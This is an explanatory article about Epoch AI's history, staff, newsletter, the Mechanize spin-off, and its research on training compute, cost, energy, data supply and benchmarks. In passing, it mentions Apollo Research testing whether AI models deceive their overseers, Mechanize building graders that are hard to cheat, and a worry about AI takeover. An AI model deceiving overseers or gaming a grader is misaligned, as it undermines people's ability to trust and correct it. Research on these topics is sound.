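# Epoch AI's researchers and Gradient Updates authors: who worked on what

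## Epoch AI's staff, its origins and its newsletter

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence, tests what AI models can do and forecasts where the technology is heading. Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish researcher with a background in mathematics and computer science, has led it since its founding in 2022. *Making sense of AI*, the institute's account of itself, divides its work into drivers (what goes into AI), progress (what the resulting models can do) and impacts (what they do to the economy). Its staff keep public databases of models, chips and data centers, run tests on new models, including some they wrote themselves, poll people about their use of AI and build economic models. They also take commissions. Past and present partners include Stanford's AI Index, a regular statistical survey of the field, and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation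 and Technology.

These researchers use a few terms in nearly everything they write. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Language models read and write text in *tokens*, pieces that average about 0.8 of an English word, so researchers measure both training data and model output in tokens. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the amount of its training data. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. A method that halves the compute needed has the same effect as doubling a lab's chips. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models.

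### From volunteers to an institute

Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a profile for TIME, traces Epoch AI back to a talk on rationality and AI that Sevilla gave at his old high school during his first year at the Complutense University of Madrid. Pablo Villalobos, a pupil at the school, was in the audience. In 2020 Sevilla began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen. Stuck indoors during the pandemic, he noticed that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He and Villalobos began going through hundreds of academic papers in their spare time, recording how much computing power and data each significant model had used.

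The job was too big for two people, so Sevilla paused his doctorate and called for volunteers, who by 2021 had become a working group. Their paper on training compute came out in early 2022 and got far more attention than such a dry subject usually does, and Sevilla asked philanthropic donors for money. At a retreat that April, the group decided to form an organization and chose the name Epoch with the help of a Twitter poll.

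The seven members of the founding team were Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. They set out to clarify when and how "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Sevilla told Henshall that they were following the example of William Nordhaus, the economist who gave the study of climate change a quantitative basis.

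The new institute had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has heavily funded AI safety. Rethink Priorities, a research group from that movement, was its fiscal sponsor. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a large AI safety program, advised it, as did Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who studies computing. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) also became a major funder, granting it at least $9.1 million. Epoch still depends on donors and does some paid consulting.

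Some people in the movement worried from the start that charts of how well scaling works might encourage companies to scale faster. Epoch said it did consider such harms, and had at least three times dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic. But it also thought that big companies already had huge incentives to invest, and that people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss these things in public.

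Governments found the data useful. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, each set a threshold of training compute above which stricter rules applied, and anyone drafting such a rule needs to know which models exceed it. Heim told Henshall that no other database in the world was as exhaustive and rigorous. He was not a neutral judge, since he belonged to Epoch's founding group and was still affiliated with it, though by then he was a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a policy think tank. He later led the compute team at RAND's center on AI and security, and has since left to work independently on semiconductors and AI policy. In 2023, Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people who use and oversee them.

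### Who does what

Epoch AI had 13 employees in mid-2024. By March 2026 its team page listed 22, only three of them from the founding seven: Jaime Sevilla, Anson Ho and Infante-Roldán, a software engineer who goes by Edu Roldán. Several titles had changed by December 2026, when staff pages listed Sevilla as chief executive (previously executive director), Yafah Edelman as chief strategy officer (previously head of data and trends) and Ho as a senior researcher.

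| Person | Main subject | Latest dated role |
|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | Compute trends, forecasting | Chief executive, Epoch AI (December 2026) |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Scaling, algorithmic progress, economics of AI | Google DeepMind (from August 2026) |
| Ege Erdil | Economics of running models, growth models | Co-founder, Mechanize (April 2025) |
| Matthew Barnett | Timelines, economics of automation | Co-founder, Mechanize (April 2025) |
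| Pablo Villalobos | Supply of training data | Staff researcher, Epoch AI (2024) |
| Ben Cottier | Cost of training models | Senior researcher, Epoch AI (March 2026) |
| Anson Ho | Algorithmic progress, economics of AI | Senior researcher, Epoch AI (December 2026) |
| David Owen | Benchmark trends, automation of AI research | Senior researcher, Epoch AI (March 2026) |
| Robi Rahman | Databases of chips, clusters and models | Data scientist, MIRI (2026) |
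| Josh You | AI companies' revenue and compute | Researcher, Epoch AI (March 2026) |
| Yafah Edelman | Inputs to scaling, surveys of AI use | Chief strategy officer, Epoch AI (December 2026) |
| Greg Burnham | Benchmarks, especially in mathematics | Senior researcher, Epoch AI (March 2026) |
| Luke Emberson | Trends in compute, costs and revenue | Researcher, Epoch AI (March 2026) |

The subjects are approximate, since most of these people have worked on more than one. Edelman, for example, works on what allows AI to scale, but her 2026 bylines include surveys of how American workers use AI, estimates of company revenue and a report on AI turning published security fixes into working attacks. Cottier came to Epoch from Rethink Priorities, where he was a research fellow on AI governance.

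Villalobos, Sevilla's first collaborator, is not on the March 2026 team page and had most likely left Epoch by then. He still describes himself as a staff researcher at Epoch on a forum profile, but the profile is probably out of date, since the latest post listed there is from August 2024. His current position is unclear.

Robi Rahman built Epoch's databases of machine learning hardware, GPU clusters and AI models, and now tracks the inputs to advanced AI for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to its page *Robi Rahman*. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction and wants governments to stop its development. Other former Epoch staff went to Mechanize, a company that wants to speed up AI development.

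### Gradient Updates

Epoch's papers and reports are slow to produce and go out in the institute's name. In December 2024 it launched a weekly newsletter, Gradient Updates. Erdil (2024) explained in *Announcing Gradient Updates* that it would take one question at a time and treat it less formally than a paper but in more depth than a news item. Erdil, then a senior researcher, led the newsletter and wrote most of it. His first issue dealt with how US export controls on high-performance chips had affected Chinese companies' ability to develop and deploy AI models. The second discussed how outsiders could tell that the leading models of the day were much smaller than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, and why the labs had not released larger ones.

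Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, has a different standing from Epoch's other work. Its home page carries a notice that posts reflect their authors' views and that Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse them. A forecast in an issue by Erdil is therefore Erdil's forecast, as of that date, although journalists and bloggers often write "Epoch predicts".

Erdil left in the spring of 2025, and no single writer took his place. That September, Edelman, Sevilla, Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher, co-wrote an issue on why GPT-5 had used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Thirteen people wrote the ten issues that appeared between late May and late August 2026. Ho co-wrote five of them and Denain four. Burnham wrote alone about the questions benchmarks can help answer, and Emberson and Sevilla wrote about whether demand for computing power was outrunning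 supply.

Lynette Bye was the second author of You's August 27, 2026, issue on the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. In Epoch AI's Substack archive, she is a co-author of every signed essay from that date to October 9: with Venkat Somala on the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, with David Roodman on the falling price of AI, with Jason Li on whether there will be enough work for hundreds of millions of AI agents, and with Owen on whether AI can yet automate AI research. She appears to be a writer who works with whichever researcher knows the subject, though the bylines do not show who did what.

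An August 2026 analysis of how US growth statistics miss much of Nvidia's output is a newsletter essay on Substack but is classed as a report on Epoch's own website. The two versions list the four authors in different orders, so being listed second may not mean much.

### The departure to Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett left Epoch to start Mechanize, a San Francisco company. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* quotes Besiroglu as saying, "Our goal is to fully automate work." The founders argued that AI models were still too unreliable, too poor at long tasks and too easily derailed to do most jobs, and that practicing in simulated workplaces would fix this. They began with software, because a computer can check whether code works.

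The product is a set of training environments, each of which has an instruction, a working codebase and a grader that checks whether the AI agent did the job, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Reinforcement learning then uses the grade as a reward, strengthening whatever behavior earned a good one. One engineer needs about a week to build a task and spends most of that time making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat.

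Mechanize's work resembles building benchmarks, which was part of what angered people in effective altruism. They accused researchers from a safety-minded institute, funded by donors worried about AI, of using what they had learned there to bring powerful AI closer. Some assumed that Mechanize would build on Epoch's own evaluations, but they offered no evidence. It did not help that Epoch's official account had shared the announcement and wished the founders luck, or that three months earlier the institute had needed to clarify OpenAI's role in funding its FrontierMath benchmark.

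A more careful version of the complaint was that Epoch might owe donors some of their money back. In February 2023 it was raising funds to last until September 2025. Donors who gave then may have believed they were supporting people who shared their fears, and Epoch may have spent the money after its leaders stopped sharing them.

The founders defended the company by arguing that full automation would bring explosive economic growth, and with it abundance and much higher living standards, so the sooner it came the better. Barnett added that they were betting that AI's value would come mainly from broad automation, not from what he called "geniuses in a data center". One of the company's investors drew the same contrast in its defense, saying he worried far more about the geniuses, which the big labs seemed to be pushing for, than about economically useful AI. Other defenders pointed out that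 the three had never hidden their opinions. Before they left, Barnett and Erdil had recorded hours of conversation disputing the usual arguments for an AI catastrophe.

Sevilla did not join Mechanize, but he did not disown it either. He wrote that on balance he supported faster AI development. A violent takeover by AI did not worry him much; concentration of power did, and so did the gradual loss of human influence. He had helped to start Epoch in order to get more evidence about AI and its risks, he said, and had grown more skeptical of those risks as he learned more. These were his own views and not the institute's, whose staff disagreed among themselves. He noted that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very fast and dangerous progress, both leaned heavily on Epoch's data although he disagreed with them. (Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, was on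 Epoch's list of advisers in March 2026.)

A personal remark by Sevilla caused the most offense. He said that he selfishly cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from AI, and that whether explosive growth came in ten years or twenty could matter a great deal for some older relatives. He added that he would not wait a hundred years to cut the risk of AI turning out badly for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knows would be dead by then. Critics replied that someone whose work bears on the fate of billions should not give extra weight to his own friends and family. Sevilla answered that caring more about the people one loves is normal, and that he had turned down chances to join major AI labs because he thought his work at Epoch did more good.

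"Betrayal" seems too strong. Epoch had promised to find out when and how powerful AI would come, not to delay it. It produced the datasets and forecasts that donors paid for, and people on every side of the argument use them. The complaint about money is stronger. Epoch raised funds and recruited staff among people who cared about AI safety, and Sevilla conceded that he had changed his mind often and that explaining every change took time. A donor in 2023 could easily have misunderstood the views of Epoch's leaders.

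Early in 2026, Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million from investors including Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Patrick Collison of Stripe. By August it had about 35 staff and was in talks with Google over a deal valued at $1.5 billion in total. Under the proposal, Google would hire some of the staff and take a non-exclusive license to the technology, and Mechanize would remain independent. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) links Google's interest to the weakness of its coding agents compared with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

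Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), relaying Business Insider, reported on September 12 that Google had completed its talent acquisition of Mechanize. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had also moved there, according to the report. Guive Assadi now runs what remains of Mechanize, which expects to continue its other business. The report also says the company has lost its founding team, which suggests that Erdil and Barnett have left too, but it does not name them or their new employer.

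An Epoch biography of Besiroglu still describes him as a research adviser, but the March 2026 team page does not list him among its five advisers, who include Thompson and Kokotajlo. The team page is more reliable because it is dated, so he had probably stopped advising Epoch some months before he went to Google.

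## Records and estimates of compute, cost, energy and data

Epoch's database of AI models grew out of records that Sevilla and Villalobos began keeping in 2020. It now covers more than 3,200 systems dating back to 1950, and lists each one's training compute, parameters, training data, cost and hardware where Epoch's staff could find or estimate them. Rahman's companion databases cover more than 170 AI chips and more than 500 clusters of such chips. Epoch labels a model "notable" if it advanced the state of the art, received more than 1,000 citations, was widely used or was historically important. It labels a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Most of Epoch's trend lines use one of these subsets, so they describe prominent models rather than typical ones.

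Few developers publish a model's training compute, so Epoch's staff usually calculate it. If they know how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it was trained on, they can use the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. If they know the hardware instead, they multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed reached in practice.

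Both methods proved useful in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good as OpenAI's o1, and many people suspected the company of understating the training cost. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?*, most likely written by Erdil, who wrote most of the newsletter at the time, checks DeepSeek's figures against each other. V3, from which DeepSeek made R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported running 2,048 chips for about 55 days. For both statements to be true, the chips must have run at about 23% of their top speed, which is unimpressive but believable. The article concludes that, if anything, the cost of the run was surprisingly high.

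DeepSeek's V3 cost about $5.3 million to train, at $2 per chip-hour. The reinforcement learning that turned it into R1 added perhaps $1 million, though that figure depends on a batch size DeepSeek had not disclosed. Both figures exclude salaries and experiments, so they cover much less than what most people mean by the cost of building a model.

Sevilla and colleagues' 2022 paper on compute trends covered 123 milestone systems. Training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010, in line with improvements in computer chips, and then about every six months once deep learning took off. From late 2015 they also saw a separate group of much larger models, whose compute doubled roughly every ten months. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling about every five months. The largest training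 run it knows of, for Elon Musk's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Larger ones may well exist, since the leading labs now disclose very little.

The models with the most training compute are not always the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Edelman and her co-authors, discusses the clearest example. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training (learning to predict text) as on the post-training that follows. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. In the article's illustration, a lab that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million and $2 million, respectively.

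OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and data than it had time for, with Anthropic ahead in coding, so it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. The authors expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon match pre-training compute, and the savings in training compute would end. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on guesses about OpenAI's internal choices. They also admitted that "training compute" is getting hard to define. For example, when a large model writes training data for a small one, it is unclear which model's total should include that compute.

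### What it costs to train a model

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the dollar cost of training 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. They used three methods.

In their preferred method, they took the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, reduced it by a little over a quarter for each year of age, counted the part of the hardware's value that the training run used up, and added electricity. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. They also made estimates by multiplying chip-hours by the price of renting the same chips from a cloud company. These estimates are roughly twice as high and probably too high, because big labs own their chips or negotiate private deals. For four models, they also included the cost of experiments,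 failed runs and staff. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total.

The first method shows costs growing by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1), and the rental method shows a factor of 2.6. Both methods start from the same chip-hours and differ only in how they price them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Cottier and colleagues thought individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or four, or of five for models trained on Google's own chips, which have no public price.

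If the trend held, they wrote, the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The GPT-5 essay estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost around $500 million to train. The trend line from GPT-4 gives about $300 million for that date, so Grok 4 was above the trend, though within the margin of error. If costs kept growing at the same rate from Grok 4, the largest run would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026. Labs do not publish these costs, but the forecast now looks about right or slightly late.

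Final training runs used less than 25% of the compute for research and development at each of three companies that Epoch AI examined, OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and models that were never released. In February 2026, Emberson and Edelman found that compute made up 54% to 62% of total costs at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's summary. For Anthropic, they relied on press reports of the company's own projections.

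### Data centers and who uses them

Cottier leads a project that uses satellite images and building permits to estimate how much power each large AI data center can draw, how much computing it can do and when construction will finish. Cooling equipment is one of the better clues because it stands outdoors and its capacity has to match the heat from the chips. Edelman and Rohan Parekh helped collect the data. By September 2026 the project covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

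Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. The difference is due to newer chips. The two rates imply that each watt does about 40% more computing every year, which matches the efficiency gain for AI hardware in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Amelia Michael and Cottier put the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion. Cottier has also applied the method to China, estimating in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

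Edelman, You, Venkat Somala and Emberson estimated that AI data centers worldwide could draw about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives You's estimates of which companies were using all this computing power at the end of 2025. He counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the standard AI chip of 2023) that would have the same top speed.

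| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), You concluded that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but he called his figures more tentative than Epoch's usual data. The quality of the evidence varies a lot by lab. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so You only had to assume a mix of chips. For Anthropic, he relied partly on an internal OpenAI memo about its rival. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs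 use, and estimates of how they divide them are mostly guesswork.

The labs' share is probably rising. In November 2026 You estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla asked whether the supply of compute can keep up with demand. To measure supply, they calculated how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. A chip running a model does arithmetic and fetches data from memory at the same time, so the slower of the two determines its speed. Reading a prompt is mostly arithmetic, while writing the answer is mostly fetching, because the chip needs the model's parameters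 and its stored data on the conversation again for every token. Their first estimates were far too high compared with 111 real test runs, so they adjusted the calculation to fit.

The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, a length that is common when AI agents work on software. Capacity was growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

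Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens Google processes had grown about tenfold in a year, as had an outside estimate of the total for all providers. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, they alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. So there was plenty of capacity for ordinary chat in early 2026, but possibly not for coding agents running large models.

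Comparing the two growth rates is risky because only the supply figure holds the model fixed. Many of Google's new tokens may come from small, cheap models, and the price of a given level of performance is falling fast. Still, some independent evidence points to a shortage. Josh You noted that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

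### The energy cost of a ChatGPT query

For years journalists repeated that a question to ChatGPT uses about 3 watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. You arrived at about 0.3 in February 2025, in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, with help from Erdil and Alex Erben. He took GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and chose most of his assumptions so that they would err on the high side:

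- GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer (about 400 words) takes 10¹⁴ FLOP.
- An H100 chip could do that in about 0.1 seconds at top speed. Chips serving chatbots reach only about 10% of top speed, so the answer takes one second of chip time.
- Each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws up to 1,500 watts, and on average about 70% of that. One second at 1,050 watts is 0.29 watt-hours.

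The older figure came from the researcher Alex de Vries, who used an existing estimate in 2023. It assumed that each query had 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, and that a larger model ran on less efficient chips at full power. The long answers made the most difference. You's estimate is also very uncertain. OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size, and other reasonable assumptions give 0.1 to 4 watt-hours. Queries with long inputs use much more energy, about 2.5 watt-hours for a magazine article and almost 40 for a 200-page document.

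Four months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the average query used about 0.34 watt-hours, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. Altman did not explain how OpenAI had measured this, but OpenAI has data that Josh You lacked, so the figure is some evidence for You's estimate. Google later published a similar figure for Gemini. Epoch's current estimate, by Ostrovsky, is 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, which is higher partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

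AI can use a lot of electricity even if each query uses little. You's estimate implies that ChatGPT needed 12.5 megawatts to handle the billion messages it then received each day, about 2% of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2024. If he was right, nearly all of OpenAI's power went to uses other than short text chats, such as research, training and heavier requests.

### The supply of human text

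In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They also estimated that language models would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval).

They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of text a page and four bytes a token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each number, this gives roughly 500 trillion tokens. Experiments by other researchers suggested that only 10% to 40% of this text is worth training on. But a model can read the same text several times and keep learning, which effectively multiplies the stock by three to five.

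Villalobos and colleagues estimated demand for data by averaging two projections. One continued the growth of training datasets at about 2.4 times a year. The other calculated the ideal dataset size from training compute. For a given amount of compute, a model performs best with about 20 tokens of data per parameter, and training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the ideal number of tokens is √(20C/6), where C is the compute in FLOP. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore requires only ten times as much text. In the median case, the combined projection reached the stock in 2028, with a training run of about 5×10²⁸ FLOP.

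Overtraining would use up the text sooner. A developer who expects millions of users may train a smaller model on more text than is ideal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. With five times the ideal number of tokens per parameter, the text would run out about a year earlier, in 2027. With 100 times, it would have run out in 2025, but developers have overtrained that much only with small models. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, one of its larger models, on about ten times the ideal number.

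This was the group's second forecast. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) had predicted that high-quality text would run out "before 2026". Their two median dates both fell in 2024, so the 2024 paper's summary gives the old forecast as exhaustion by 2024. They had counted as high quality only books, scientific papers and similar sources, plus a roughly equal amount of web text, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. By that definition the text did run out on time, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. But by then other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages work better than the curated collections, which made the stock about five times larger, and that repeating text does little harm, which increased it by another factor of two to five. Villalobos and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their assumptions were unrealistic,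 and gave only a 20% chance that lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040.

There is little sign so far that the text has run out. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on 32 to 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3, according to Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026). That is about a tenth of the estimated stock, and a dataset of that size growing 2.4 times a year would not reach 300 trillion tokens until late 2028. American labs do not say how much text they use. However, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team said that data had replaced compute as the main constraint on its best models, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, so good text may be getting scarce well before text as a whole does. Villalobos and his co-authors expected developers to get around a shortage, most likely by using text written by AI. In 2024, training on such text worked reliably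 only in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

### Four limits to scaling

In August 2024 Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues combined these lines of work in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which estimated how large a training run could be by the end of the decade, given latency and the likely supply of power, chips and data. Latency matters because a model has to finish processing one batch of data before it can learn from the next, and signals take time to travel between chips, so adding chips eventually stops making a run faster. The paper concluded that a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power was the tightest limit. The chip supply would allow runs about 50,000 times as large as GPT-4's, data about 80,000 times and latency about a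 million times, though the ranges were very wide, especially for data.

A run of that size would be 400 times as large as Grok 4's. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, one would reach that size in early 2029.

In December 2025, Ho, Edelman, You and Denain argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Electricity is cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually pay for power, even if it has to bring in its own gas turbines. Ostrovsky notes that xAI opened a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days this way. A frontier training run may need 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than any single US power plant could supply. In October 2025, Sevilla and Anton Troynikov sketched a run of that size spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart.

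Money may be the harder limit. The 2024 study examined what is technically possible, and noted that a run of this size would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Josh You pointed out in May 2026 that the leading labs have been growing faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of its chips, which cannot go on for more than a few years. After that, quadrupling their compute every year would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI infrastructure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thought that would be feasible only if AI had begun speeding up economic growth dramatically.

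## Statistical studies and tests of what models can do

Models would keep improving even if the supply of compute stopped growing, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the pace of these gains in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next token in standard text collections from Wikipedia and the older Penn Treebank corpus. Most of the results came from about 200 published papers, and the group tested 25 models itself.

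A model's error on such a test is called its loss. Ho and colleagues took a scaling law for loss (L), with N parameters and D training tokens, and added the passage of time (t, in years):

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−qt)

The first term is the error from having too few parameters and the second is the error from having too little data. Both shrink every year even if N and D stay the same, and p and q measure how fast. The group tried about 90 versions of this formula and kept one that did well at predicting results for models left out of the fit.

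They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every eight months means that a model needs 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, times less compute each year for the same performance. The ends of the interval give yearly reductions of about 6.3 and 1.8 times.

Adding compute still mattered more, accounting for 60% to 95% of the improvement. Between 2014 and 2023, compute budgets grew about a million times, while better algorithms had the same effect as increasing compute by another factor of 22,000. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and no two models in the data differ by nearly that much. Researchers also tended to adopt new methods while building bigger models, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reasoning methods that later made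 post-training so productive.

The main objection is that there may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing modern methods with LSTMs, a type of network common before the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. For very small models, all the innovations tested made training only about eight times more efficient. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from LSTMs to transformers made up 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with about 20%. If the newer study is right, the figure of 2.8 times a year averages a few big jumps and long periods of slow refinement, and people training small models gained far less than the big labs did. Ho and colleagues had warned that the gains might depend on scale.

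### The Chinchilla replication

The scaling law that Ho's group extended comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model they trained. In its original form the law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponents α and β determine how to divide a compute budget C between parameters and data. The best number of parameters is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)), so if α and β are equal, parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

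Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You (2024) tried to reproduce this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, but the original paper contained a chart with a dot for each training run. A dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its color gave the loss. They extracted the positions and colors from the PDF and matched each color to the chart's color scale, which gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs and set aside five outliers.

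The published formula did not fit these points, for two reasons. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early because they had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them. They confirmed the averaging mistake after Besiroglu and his co-authors published.

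The early stop also explained why the original estimate had such a narrow range. Hoffmann's team had put the exponent β/(α+β) between 0.454 and 0.455. That precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and they had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit gave 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02.

The correction strengthened the case for the Chinchilla paper's main advice. The faulty formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20, and their two other methods also gave 20. The corrected formula gives about 20 too, the figure that Villalobos and colleagues used to forecast when human text would run out. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice robust. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a new extraction of data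 from the Chinchilla paper's charts. The extracted data gave an interval more than 40 times as wide as the published one, close to what Besiroglu's group had found.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Loss is a poor measure of whether a model can fix a bug or prove a theorem, so researchers also use benchmarks. In 2024, Owen studied how predictable benchmark scores are. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve as training compute grows, staying near zero, then climbing steeply, then leveling off. Forecasting is hardest before the climb, because the scores give almost no indication of when it will start.

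The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability, uses the same kind of curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, in work that Google DeepMind paid for and two of its researchers co-wrote. They assume that

score = σ(s × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The group fitted all of these numbers at once to 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take.

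By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. But a single score doesn't show where each model is strong. In 2025 Burnham found that general ability and a second factor explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. He called the second factor "Claudiness", a mixture of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics that is typical of Anthropic's models. The pattern has lasted on separate indexes for mathematics and software, where Astra set a record in mathematics and Fable 5.1 beat Astra by three points in software.

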